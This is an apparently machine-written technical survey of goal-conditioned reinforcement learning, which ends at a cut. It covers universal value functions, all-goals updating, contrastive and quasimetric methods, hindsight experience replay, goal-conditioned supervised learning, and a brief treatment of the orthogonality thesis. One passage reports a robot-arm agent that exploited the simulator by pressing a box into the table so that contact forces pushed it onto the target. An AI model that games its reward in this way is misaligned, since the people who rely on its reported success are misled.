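# Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning: Universal Value Functions, Hindsight Relabeling and Generalization to New Goals

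## Agents that take a goal as an input

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to reach many different goals. The agent receives a goal along with its observation and adjusts its behavior to match. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm this way to push a box to varying positions on a table. The network takes the target position as three numbers, and the same network can move the box to a new position when those numbers change. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a single objective built into its reward signal, and a new objective usually requires more training.

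Roboticists like goal-conditioned reinforcement learning because a useful robot has to do more than one thing. The approach also bears on the orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Both the engineering and the philosophy rest on a few definitions, which a very small example can illustrate.

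### Reinforcement learning in a ten-cell corridor

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) describe the field's central problem as an agent learning to behave by trial and error. For example, suppose a corridor has ten cells, numbered 1 to 10, with a charging dock in cell 10. A small robot starts in some cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. An episode (one attempt) ends when the robot reaches the dock or runs out of time. Researchers call such a problem a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

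| Part | Symbol | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | The robot's cell |
| Action | a | Left or right |
| Transition probabilities | p | Right from cell 4 leads to cell 5 with probability 1 (on a slippery floor, perhaps 0.8) |
| Reward | r | 1 for the step that arrives at the dock, 0 for every other step |
| Discount factor | γ | 0.9, so that a reward loses a tenth of its worth with each step of delay |

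A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some step onward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An asterisk marks the values under the best possible policy. In the corridor, Q\*(9, right) is 1 because that step reaches the dock. Q\*(8, right) is 0.9 because the reward comes one step later. Moving right from cell 1, nine steps from the dock, has a value of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Moving left from cell 8 adds two steps, so its value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. With these values in a table, the robot needs no map or plan, because it can compare the two entries for its current cell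 and take the action with the larger value.

The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and E averages over the possible next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. For cell 8 this gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, as before.

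Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, turns the equation into a procedure. After every step the agent moves its old estimate part of the way toward the right-hand side:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the table starts at zero, the first arrival at the dock raises the entry for (9, right) to 0.5. The next time the robot steps from cell 8 to cell 9, the entry for (8, right) rises to 0.225, although that step earned no reward. In this way, value spreads backward from the dock, cell by cell. Watkins showed that the table converges to the optimal values under certain assumptions. One of them, as Kaelbling notes in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

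Because of the maximum, the update uses the value of the best next action in the table, whatever the robot actually does next. A robot that wanders at random can therefore still learn the values of heading straight for the dock. This is called off-policy learning, because the agent learns about one policy while another generates its behavior. On-policy methods learn only about the policy that is acting.

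Off-policy learning also lets an agent reuse old experience. The agent stores each transition, the record (s, a, r, s′) of one step, in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The best-known algorithm of this kind, the deep Q-network, replaces the table with a neural network, because a robot with a camera encounters too many states to give each one a row. Training minimizes the squared difference between the network's output and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

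### Adding the goal

Suppose now that the dock can be in any of the ten cells. An engineer could train ten separate tables, one for each dock position, or a single goal-conditioned agent that takes the dock's position g as an extra input. The agent's policy is then π(a | s, g) and its value function is Q(s, a, g).

The formal setting is a goal-augmented decision process. The version in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends an ordinary decision process with a goal space G, a probability distribution over the goals the agent will face, and a map φ from each state to a goal. The reward r(s, a, g) also depends on the goal, and the agent maximizes its expected return averaged over goals.

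Mathematically, a goal-conditioned problem can be treated as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) gives the standard reduction, which treats the pair (s, g) as one larger state. Within an episode, s changes as before and g stays fixed. The corridor becomes ten separate corridors with 100 states in total, and the Bellman equation applies unchanged. Most methods for goal-conditioned agents exploit the fact that all ten corridors work the same way, which the reduction leaves out.

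A goal also needs a test for whether the agent has met it. Andrychowicz and colleagues give each goal g a function f_g(s), which equals 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. The simplest goal is one complete state. A goal can also specify only a property of the state, such as "x equals 3" for a point moving on a plane, which every state on a vertical line satisfies. The map φ takes a state and returns a goal that the state satisfies, called the achieved goal. In the robot-arm experiments, the state contains the angles and velocities of all the joints and the position, rotation and velocity of the box. The goal is only the position of the box, so φ returns that position and the reward does not depend on where the arm ends up.

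Goal spaces are usually subsets of the state space, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), though some researchers write goals in natural language.

The typical reward is sparse, meaning that it registers success and nothing else. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, gives the common form:

r(s, a, g) = 0 if the distance between φ(s′) and g is at most ε, and −1 otherwise

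The tolerance ε is a small margin of error. Other papers use 1 and 0 in place of 0 and −1. Under the −1 version, every step short of the goal lowers the total reward, so faster routes score higher. Sparse rewards are attractive because nobody has to design them. Andrychowicz and colleagues contrast them with an earlier project on stacking one brick on another, whose cost function had five terms that needed careful weighting. But an untrained agent seldom reaches its goal by accident, so nearly every reward it receives is −1 and it has little to learn from. The best-known remedy, hindsight relabeling, treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did reach.

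Researchers normally report a success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent meets its goal, though definitions of success vary a little. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) counts a goal as achieved if the agent is at the goal, or within ε of it, when the episode ends. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) ends the episode on arrival and gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so the expected return equals the probability of reaching the goal within the time limit. A puck that slides across its target and past it succeeds under the second definition but fails under the first.

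A success rate doesn't measure how long an agent takes to reach a goal, and because it averages over goals, it doesn't show whether the agent reaches all of them equally reliably. In the corridor, if goals are evenly distributed, a robot that always reaches nine of the cells and never reaches the tenth scores 90%, the same as a robot that reaches every cell nine times out of ten.

### New goals and new tasks

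Moving the dock from cell 10 to cell 3 gives the robot a new goal, which changes the reward but not the transition probabilities. Jamming a door between cells 5 and 6, or swapping the robot's left and right motors, gives it a new task, because the same action in the same cell now leads somewhere else.

The terminology is not settled. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation on agents that must handle new situations without practice, uses "task generalisation" for new rewards and "dynamics generalisation" for changed physics. To test dynamics generalisation, Jeen trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values, then tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times.

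The distinction matters because it determines whether the agent can reuse old experience. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that the goal influences the agent's actions but not the environment's dynamics. A record that "right from cell 4 led to cell 5" stays true wherever the dock is, so the agent can learn from it about any goal. The record becomes false if someone swaps the motors. Good performance on new goals is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well on new tasks.

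### From one table for all goals to many value functions

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for agents whose goal changes while they operate, such as a delivery robot that goes wherever its users send it. DG stands for distance to goal. The algorithm keeps a table of DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent starts with action a and then takes the best route. It uses no reward function or discount. The value is 0 when s and g are the same, and otherwise it is 1 plus the expected remaining distance after the first step.

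Kaelbling's most influential idea was all-goals updating. Suppose the robot is on its way to cell 10 and steps right from cell 4 to cell 5. A conventional learner would revise its estimate of that step's value only for goal 10, while Kaelbling's algorithm revises it for every possible goal. The estimated distance is 1 step for goal 5 and 6 steps for goal 10. For goal 2 it is 4 steps, compared with 2 if the robot had gone left, so the agent learns how to get to cell 2 while traveling away from it. Kaelbling remarks that the goal in such an update is relevant only for bookkeeping. The extra updates don't speed up progress toward the current goal, but when goals changed, the method needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning required.

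The table grows quickly because it needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. That comes to 200 entries in the corridor and 400 million in a warehouse of 10,000 cells with four directions of movement. The computation at each step also grows in proportion to the number of states. To address this, Kaelbling had the agent navigate by way of landmarks. In a small grid world with unreliable movement, the landmark version ran more than three times as fast and learned more quickly at first, but settled at somewhat lower performance.

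Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018), in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, restate all-goals updating as Q-learning with a separate table for each goal. They explain that because Q-learning is off-policy, the agent can update every table from the same stream of behavior, and all the tables converge to their optimal values if it keeps visiting every state and action.

A second line of work kept the parallel learning but no longer used a list of states as goals. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) built a robot controller out of many small learners called demons. Each demon has its own policy, reward and rule for when an attempt ends. One might estimate how long the robot has before it hits a wall, and another might learn to turn the robot toward a light.

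In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 time steps while eight demons learned from the same data, each to maximize a different sensor reading. All eight learned near-optimal behavior. A single demon that controlled the robot during its own training took about 25,000 steps to reach similar competence, so training eight one after another would have taken roughly 200,000. Sutton and colleagues suggested that thousands or millions of demons could have learned from the same data. They did not test this in that experiment, but they did run thousands of demons at once on laptop computers.

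Each of Horde's demons has its own weights, so, as with separate tables, a new goal requires a new demon that starts from nothing. Veeriah and colleagues instead tested a single network that takes the goal as an input, in a two-room grid world where any of 5,728 possible images could be the goal. When training covered all the goals, the agent mastered every one in around 3 million steps. When the experimenters withheld some goals from training, the agent still learned to reach about 60% of them, although a separate table for any of those goals would have stayed blank.

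### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and his examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi without end.

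Bostrom's phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to become less intelligent may not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only logical possibility, which does not imply that engineers could easily give a powerful system the goal of their choice.

An agent that takes its goal as an input seems to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, because the user can change the goal while the agent's weights, and so its skill, stay fixed. Bostrom's supporting remark that intelligent search "can be performed in the service of any goal" almost describes such an agent. Kaelbling's table is the clearest example, since once it holds the correct distances, it guides the robot equally well to every cell. But it stores and updates a separate entry for every goal, which no agent can do in a large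 world. The agent that Veeriah and colleagues trained had to apply its skill to goals it was not trained on, and it failed on about two in five of them.

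## One value function for many goals

In the corridor, a dock in cell 6 and a dock in cell 7 have similar values from almost every starting cell. Separate tables and demons don't use this similarity. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed a single function, V(s, g) or Q(s, a, g), that estimates the value of every state for every goal, called a universal value function approximator (UVFA). All the goals share one set of weights, so training on cell 6 also shifts the estimates for cell 7, and the network outputs a value even for a goal that wasn't in training. The accuracy of that value depends partly on how the network combines the state with the goal.

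### Two network designs

The simplest design joins the state and the goal into one long input for an ordinary neural network. Schaul and colleagues call this the concatenated architecture. Their alternative, the two-stream architecture, has one network for states and another for goals. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of n numbers, and a simple function such as the dot product combines the two lists:

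V(s, g) ≈ x(s) · y(g) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

Here x(s) is the embedding of the state, y(g) is the embedding of the goal, and n is the rank. If the goals are themselves states, the two networks can share their early layers, so features learned from visiting a state can be reused when that state becomes a goal. In a reversible environment such as the corridor, where the trip from cell 3 to cell 8 takes as long as the trip back, one network can produce both embeddings.

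In their conference slides, Schaul and colleagues report that the two-stream design "works better", but researchers have often chosen the concatenated network for convenience. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021), for instance, uses it because it is simple and fits easily into many existing algorithms.

### Filling in a table by hand

The two-stream design can also be trained faster, in two stages. Suppose an engineer knows the optimal value of every trip from four starting cells to three dock positions in the corridor, except the trip from cell 10 to a dock in cell 7. A trip of n steps has the value 0.9^(n−1). The pairs of numbers in parentheses are rank-2 embeddings, explained below.

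| | Dock in cell 3 (1, 0.590) | Dock in cell 5 (0.810, 0.729) | Dock in cell 7 (0.656, 0.900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in cell 1 (0.9, 0) | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| Start in cell 2 (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| Start in cell 9 (0, 1) | 0.590 | 0.729 | 0.900 |
| Start in cell 10 (0, 0.9) | 0.531 | 0.656 | ? |

The first stage finds two numbers per row and two per column whose dot products reproduce the eleven known entries, without using what the rows and columns stand for. The pairs in parentheses are one solution. For a start in cell 1 and a dock in cell 5, the dot product is 0.9 × 0.810 + 0 × 0.729 = 0.729. In this solution, the first number of a dock's pair happens to measure how easily the robot gets there from the left, and the second how easily it gets there from the right.

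The embedding of cell 10 comes from its two known entries, and the embedding of the dock in cell 7 comes from the other three rows. Their dot product, 0 × 0.656 + 0.9 × 0.900 = 0.81, gives the missing entry. The dock is three steps away, so the correct value is also 0.9² = 0.81. Other embeddings fit the known entries equally well, but they all give 0.81 for the missing one.

At rank 1, with one number per row and column, no solution fits the known entries, because the docks' values at cells 2 and 9 are in opposite orders. At rank 3, the known entries can be fitted with any value in the missing entry, so they no longer determine it.

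So far the method has embeddings only for cells that appear in the table. In the second stage, the state network learns by ordinary regression to output (0.9, 0) for cell 1, (1, 0) for cell 2 and so on, and the goal network learns the docks' embeddings in the same way. The trained goal network then produces an embedding for a dock in cell 6, which has no column in the table. If that embedding were midway between the network's outputs for cells 5 and 7, the estimated value from cell 9 would be 0.8145, compared with the correct value of 0.81.

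This example is simpler than most because the starts lie at the ends and the docks between them. The table for all ten cells does not factor exactly at rank 2, and larger environments are at best approximately low-rank. Schaul and colleagues still found that the two-stage method trained about ten times faster than adjusting both networks together from the start. The two-stage method cannot train a concatenated network, which has no separate embeddings to serve as targets.

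### How well the values transfer to new goals

A small error in an estimated value does not always change the agent's actions, so Schaul and colleagues also measured policy quality. The agent chooses actions randomly, with higher probability for those with higher estimated values. They average its discounted return over all starting states and rescale the result so that a uniformly random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. Unlike a success rate, this measure penalizes slow routes.

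Most of the experiments took place in small grid worlds, one with four connected rooms and another, Lava World, with deadly lava blocks and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. In the first set, the network was trained on the correct values for some state-goal pairs and tested on the rest. Policy quality became optimal at a low rank, while the value errors kept shrinking as the rank increased. That is plausible, since a policy only needs the order of the actions to be right. In the four-room world at rank 3, one of the three numbers appeared to separate corners from interiors, and the other two appeared to encode the room. At rank 7, policy quality fell gradually as more of the value table was removed.

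Schaul and colleagues tested generalization to new goals in a single 7 × 7 room of Lava World, with states and goals both given as grids of pixels. They trained on a random half of the possible goals at rank 7, which was enough for about 90% policy quality on those goals. On the other half, they report that policy quality was still "useful". A random half is an easy test because most of the held-out cells are close to a training goal. Policy quality was much lower in a separate experiment where all the test goals were in a room with no training goals.

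Even when the first estimates for new goals are poor, they can reduce the training needed later. In a three-room Lava World, a network that had already learned the training goals performed well on the test goals after about 1,000 further samples, while an identical network starting from scratch needed about 100,000. The 1,000 samples don't include the earlier training, so the saving is largest when new goals keep arriving.

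### Learning values from experience

An agent is not given correct values, so one approach Schaul and colleagues tried was to estimate them with a Horde that had one demon per goal. They put the demons' estimates in a table, with a row for each recorded transition and a column for each demon, and applied the two-stage method to it. In a three-room Lava World with 12 demons, prediction errors were generally no larger on 25 goals without a demon than on the 12 goals with one. The results depended on how much experience the demons had, and were poor below a fairly sharp threshold.

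Schaul and colleagues scaled this up to the Atari game Ms Pacman, where eating each pellet was a separate goal, specified by the pellet's two coordinates. They trained 150 demons on the screen images, one per pellet, and built a UVFA from 29 of them. For five randomly picked pellets outside the 29, the UVFA's map of values over the maze resembled the one that pellet's own demon had learned. This evidence is visual, and they describe their checks of actual play as preliminary and give no score.

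Their other solution was to use Q-learning directly, without the demons, and choose a random goal g for each recorded transition. The reward is 1 if the step reaches g and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor drops to 0 on arrival to end the attempt. Q-learning moves each estimate toward a target that is itself partly an estimate, a practice called bootstrapping. Changing one entry in a table leaves the others alone, but updating one estimate in a UVFA also changes the estimates for other states and goals, including those that later updates will use as targets, so errors can compound. Schaul and colleagues found the process prone to instability. Smaller learning rates sometimes helped but slowed learning. The researchers also replaced the dot product with γ raised to the distance between the two embeddings, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1, where the correct values lie.

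With that change, they trained a UVFA in a two-room, 10 × 10 Lava World for 10,000 updates, holding out various shares of the state-goal pairs. It never matched optimal behavior, but it generalized well as long as training covered about a quarter of the pairs. Andrychowicz and colleagues built on this bootstrapped version to train their robot arm.

### Learning the probability of arrival

Schaul and colleagues noted that a UVFA with these rewards approximates the discounted probability of reaching g. For example, suppose the agent has a one in ten chance of being stopped after every step. With γ at 0.9 and a suitably scaled reward, Q(s, a, g) is exactly the probability that the agent is at g when it is stopped. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned Schaul and colleagues' observation into a training method that needs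 neither bootstrapping nor a reward function.

Estimating that probability becomes a sorting exercise. For each recorded state and action, the method draws a later state from the same trajectory, at a random delay, and a second state at random from the whole record. A two-stream network learns to give the real future a high score and the random state a low one. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the ideal score is

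f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g | s, a) is the probability that g turns up as the later state, and p(g) is how often g turns up in random draws. Suppose the dock makes up 2% of random draws, 8% of the futures that follow a step to the right, and 4% of those that follow a step to the left. The scores are log 4 and log 2, so the robot goes right. The 2% is the same for both actions and has no effect on the choice.

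The probabilities describe the behavior that produced the data, averaged over whatever goals the agent was pursuing, which may not be the best possible behavior. A short path beside a ledge may score badly if the robot usually fell off during data collection, even though a careful robot could use it safely. The agent therefore has to alternate between improving its policy and collecting new data. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that one such round improves the policy, up to a small error, but only for a version of the method that discards some of the training examples. Discarding them sometimes hurt performance, so the main experiments used the version that the proof does not cover.

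In those experiments, contrastive RL beat a standard algorithm with hindsight relabeling on most tasks. When the agent observed the state directly, contrastive RL was the only method that solved, without demonstrations, a task in which a robot arm moves an object from one bin to another. An approach that explicitly models future states did better than contrastive RL at steering a four-legged "ant" robot through a maze, where the goal was a pair of coordinates. Contrastive RL also scored highest in five of six comparisons on recorded ant-maze data, although its strongest competitor there did no goal relabeling.

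*Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies a systematic error that arises when an episode can end in failure, such as a fall. The method draws its positive examples only from states before the failure, so it overestimates the chance of reaching a goal.

### Building in the triangle inequality

The temporal distance from s to g, written d(s, g), is the number of steps that an optimal policy needs to get from one to the other. Going from cell 2 to cell 9 can't take longer than going from 2 to 5 and then from 5 to 9, since the detour is itself one way to make the trip. This is the triangle inequality:

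d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Temporal distances can differ by direction. For example, a car rolls down a hill more easily than it climbs one. A quasimetric is a function that obeys the triangle inequality, is never negative, and gives zero from any state to itself, but need not be symmetric.

If every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discount, the optimal value V\*(s, g) is −d(s, g). *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that the optimal values of any goal-reaching problem form a quasimetric once the sign is reversed, and that every quasimetric arises from some such problem. With a single goal, any function of the state can be the optimal value function of some problem. Learning about all goals at once is harder because there is more to learn, but the optimal values for different goals constrain one another.

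A dot product does not enforce these constraints, and an ordinary distance between embeddings from the same network makes the trip out and the trip back equally long. Researchers have designed networks whose outputs obey the triangle inequality whatever their weights. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that adds a symmetric distance to an asymmetric term.

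Wang and colleagues trained a network of this type with a new objective, which maximizes the average distance between random pairs of states while requiring d(s, s′) to be no more than the cost of the step for every recorded transition from s to s′. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, which separate until the shortest chain is taut. In the corridor, the seven steps between cells 2 and 9 each cost 1, so the triangle inequality caps d(2, 9) at 7, and the maximization raises it to 7. With enough coverage of states and goals, the method recovers the optimal distances without bootstrapping, even from data collected by an aimless policy.

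To separate the effects of the network and the objective, Wang and colleagues tested several combinations of the two on MountainCar, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. All the methods learned from random driving. The scores below are for reaching nine different states, on a scale where a planner with full knowledge of the environment scores 100.

| Training method | Ordinary network | Quasimetric network |
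|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with relabeled goals | 22 | 86 |
| Contrastive RL | 54 | 72 |
| Wang and colleagues' objective | not tested (73 with a symmetric distance) | 86 |

On this problem the network accounts for nearly all the improvement over Q-learning. The objective matters more on simulated robot arms, where actions are continuous. There, a Q-learning method with a quasimetric network was among the worst performers, while the full method learned to push a block with roughly a fifth of the data that contrastive RL needed. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to Q-learning's intermediate values. These belong to imperfect policies and need not obey the triangle inequality, so the network cannot always represent them.

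Their derivation assumes that each action has one fixed result. On a slippery floor, the method would treat a lucky step as repeatable, and its distances would be too short. The method still worked from camera images, which violate the assumption because an image omits part of the state. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) still makes the same assumption.

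Other researchers use the triangle inequality without building it into the network. If V is γ to the power of d, adding distances corresponds to multiplying values, so an agent can estimate V(s, g) as the largest product V(s, w) × V(w, g) over intermediate states w. *Transitive RL* (2025) uses this method and traces the idea to Kaelbling's 1993 paper. It restricts w to states in the recorded data, because a maximum over many noisy estimates tends to select ones that are too high.

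### Describing a goal by its distances

A UVFA normally receives the goal in the format the environment provides, such as joint angles or a photograph. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) replaces this input with a list of the temporal distances from every state to the goal. For example, a dock in cell 3 of the corridor becomes (2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7).

Their sufficiency theorem shows that some policy that receives only the current state and this list is optimal for every goal. The proof constructs such a policy. For each action, the policy looks up the distance to the goal from each possible next state, raises γ to that distance, and averages the results. It then takes the action with the highest average. From cell 5, a step left leads to a cell at distance 1 and a step right to a cell at distance 3, so the robot goes left. The construction relies on exact distances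 and transition probabilities, so the theorem shows that an optimal policy exists but does not establish whether training will find it. A companion theorem shows that the list excludes irrelevant detail. For example, two photographs of the same scene in different light produce the same list, provided the agent can always tell the underlying state from an image.

A list with one entry for every state is impractical, so Park and colleagues train a two-stream value function and use its goal embedding as a compressed substitute. They then train a separate policy that takes the embedding as its goal input. Schaul and colleagues had already suggested using goal embeddings as features. The embedding's quality depends on the value function, and *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that bootstrapped methods of this type can overestimate values when no recorded route connects the state to the goal.

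Park and colleagues tested the idea on OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks in which agents learn from recorded data alone. Across 13 tasks in which agents had direct access to the state, the average score was 41 with dual representations and 34 with the raw goals. The averages were 39 and 33 when they trained the policy with contrastive RL instead, and 23 and 20 when they used an imitation method.

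A better description of the goal evidently helps some kinds of task much more than others. In the main comparison, the whole average gain comes from the five robot-arm tasks, where the mean rises from about 30 to 50. On the eight navigation tasks, the mean falls from about 37 to 36, and on one of them, in which a four-legged robot dribbles a ball, the score drops from 47 to 31. The contrastive RL results follow the same pattern.

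The experiments also showed a weakness of processing states and goals separately. On two puzzles observed through a camera, agents with raw goals scored 22 and 65, while agents with dual representations or any other learned representation scored 0. The raw-goal agents stacked the state and goal images and processed them together. When Park and colleagues made them process the images separately, their scores also fell to 0. On five of six tasks, choosing actions directly from the two-stream value function was also worse than training a separate, unrestricted network. Park and colleagues suggest that a dot product can capture where a goal is without capturing all the detail that control requires. In an ant maze, for example, the robot's position is enough to describe the goal, but moving the legs depends on every joint angle.

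## Hindsight relabeling and its bias

A UVFA trained by Q-learning on sparse rewards needs some successful attempts. Hindsight relabeling supplies them by changing the recorded goal after an attempt. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the best-known version, hindsight experience replay (HER), and illustrate it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary algorithm learns only that the shot missed, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further right.

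### A four-bit episode

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, an episode lasts n steps, and the reward is −1 at every step where the row differs from a randomly chosen goal. Suppose n = 4, the row starts at 0000, the goal is 1101, and an untrained agent flips bits 1, 3, 1 and 4.

| Step | Before | Action | After | Reward for goal 1101 | Reward for goal 0011 |
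|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1000 | Flip bit 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1010 | Flip bit 1 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0010 | Flip bit 4 | 0011 | −1 | 0 |

The agent never reaches 1101, so every reward in the original record is −1. HER stores the four transitions a second time with 0011, where the agent ended up, as the goal, and recomputes the rewards, so the last step now has a reward of 0. Q-learning can propagate value from that transition back to rows two or three flips away. A neural network can also generalize to other goals, since flipping a bit that differs from the goal is correct for any goal. The agent may therefore learn to reach 1101 without ever reaching it in training.

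The wasted moves do no harm because Q-learning values an action by its best continuation. The agent used two extra steps by flipping bit 1 and then flipping it back. If the attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal and γ is 0.98, flipping bit 3 at the start has a value of −1 for the goal 0011, while flipping bit 1 has a value of about −2.94.

The full procedure repeats four steps:

1. The agent receives a starting state and a goal, and acts on its current policy with some random variation.
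2. It stores each transition with the original goal and the reward for that goal.
3. For each transition it also picks one or more goals from states it has reached, recomputes the reward, and stores a copy for each.
4. It trains on random samples from the replay buffer.

A deep Q-network without relabeling solved the problem for up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With HER, it easily solved 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states would not produce this improvement, because the agent already visits varied states and there are too many to explore.

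HER only works with an off-policy learner. The agent flipped bit 1 while aiming for 1101 and might have chosen a different action if its goal had been 0011, so the relabeled record would bias the updates of an on-policy method.

A relabeled transition must remain valid under the new goal, which it does as long as the goal does not affect the dynamics. HER also needs the map φ and a reward function that it can evaluate for any goal.

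### Results on a robot arm

The main experiments used a simulated seven-joint arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm moves a box across a table with its fingers locked. In the sliding task, it hits a puck so that it stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it lifts a box to a point in the air, and half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. An attempt counted as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

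The learning algorithm was DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous actions in which one network chooses the action and another estimates its value. DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rare states led to some progress, but only on the sliding task. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly after two and a half to six hours of training on eight processor cores. HER helped even when every episode had the same goal.

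Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried shaped rewards, which score the agent on how close the object is to the target. The agent solved none of the tasks with any version they tried, with or without HER. They suggest that this is because a shaped reward measures something other than success and penalizes early clumsy attempts, so in some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all. But the shaped rewards were all fairly simple functions of distance, and the researchers acknowledge that successful projects of this kind usually use more complicated ones.

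In the pushing task, the agent learned to press the box into the tabletop so that the simulator's contact forces pushed it out onto the target. The researchers added a penalty for overlapping objects to the sparse reward, so the reward in that task no longer depended only on whether the agent succeeded.

They then tried the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm. It succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, because it had trained on exact box positions and could not handle small errors in the estimated positions. After retraining in simulation with random noise of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. At the start of each trial, a separate network estimated the box's position from a camera image. The policy then acted inside a simulation of the scene, while the real arm copied the simulated joint angles. So the trials are good evidence that the simulated movements work on real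 hardware, but they don't show that the policy can react to a real box that slips.

### Which goals to replay

Step 3 of the procedure leaves open which goals to use. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four strategies.

| Strategy | Source of the replacement goals |
|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the same episode |
| Future | k random states from later in the same episode |
| Episode | k random states from anywhere in the same episode |
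| Random | k random states from the whole of training |

In the four-bit episode, the future strategy could relabel step 2 with 1010, 0010 or 0011, all of which the agent went on to reach. The episode strategy could also pick 1000, the state the agent left in that step.

Every strategy except random solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly at any value of k, the number of relabeled copies stored for each original transition. Only the future strategy came close to solving sliding, and it did best overall with k at 4 or 8. At k = 4, 80% of the replayed data is relabeled. Above k = 8, performance fell because too little of the data kept the agent's original goals.

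Relabeling also produces goals that become harder as the agent's skill grows, starting with ones that random movement can reach. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this as an implicit curriculum, which nobody has to design.

### Imitating relabeled attempts

Relabeled data can train a policy without a value function. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) treats every attempt as a demonstration of how to reach the states it passed through. In its method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), a network takes the current state, a later state as the goal and, optionally, the number of steps between them, and learns to output the action the agent took. The agent then collects new attempts with the improved policy, adds them to the data and trains again.

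A 50-step attempt yields 1,225 training examples, because each state can be paired with every later one. Most of these examples cover short trips, with 49 pairs one step apart and only one pair 49 steps apart. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (2023) confirms this bias with measurements in three environments.

GCSL imitates the detour in the four-bit episode, whereas Q-learning would discard it. In GCSL's training data, flipping bit 1 is the correct first action from 0000 when the goal is 0011 and four steps remain. This is correct under Ghosh and colleagues' objective, which is the probability of being at the goal when time runs out, with no credit for arriving early. They acknowledge that the method could in theory learn roundabout routes, but the routes in their experiments were fairly direct.

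"Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning" compares GCSL on five simulated tasks with a value-based algorithm that uses HER and with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that cannot use relabeled goals. GCSL ended much closer to the goal than both alternatives on block pushing and on manipulating an object with a robotic claw, and slightly closer on a lunar-landing game. PPO did slightly better at opening a door. GCSL was also less sensitive to settings such as network size across the nine combinations tested.

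GCSL depends on collecting fresh data, and it learned much more slowly when a fixed policy collected everything. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that fits the relabeled examples perfectly is optimal at reaching goals, provided the data cover all the possibilities and each action in a given state always has the same result.

### Relabeling as inverse reinforcement learning

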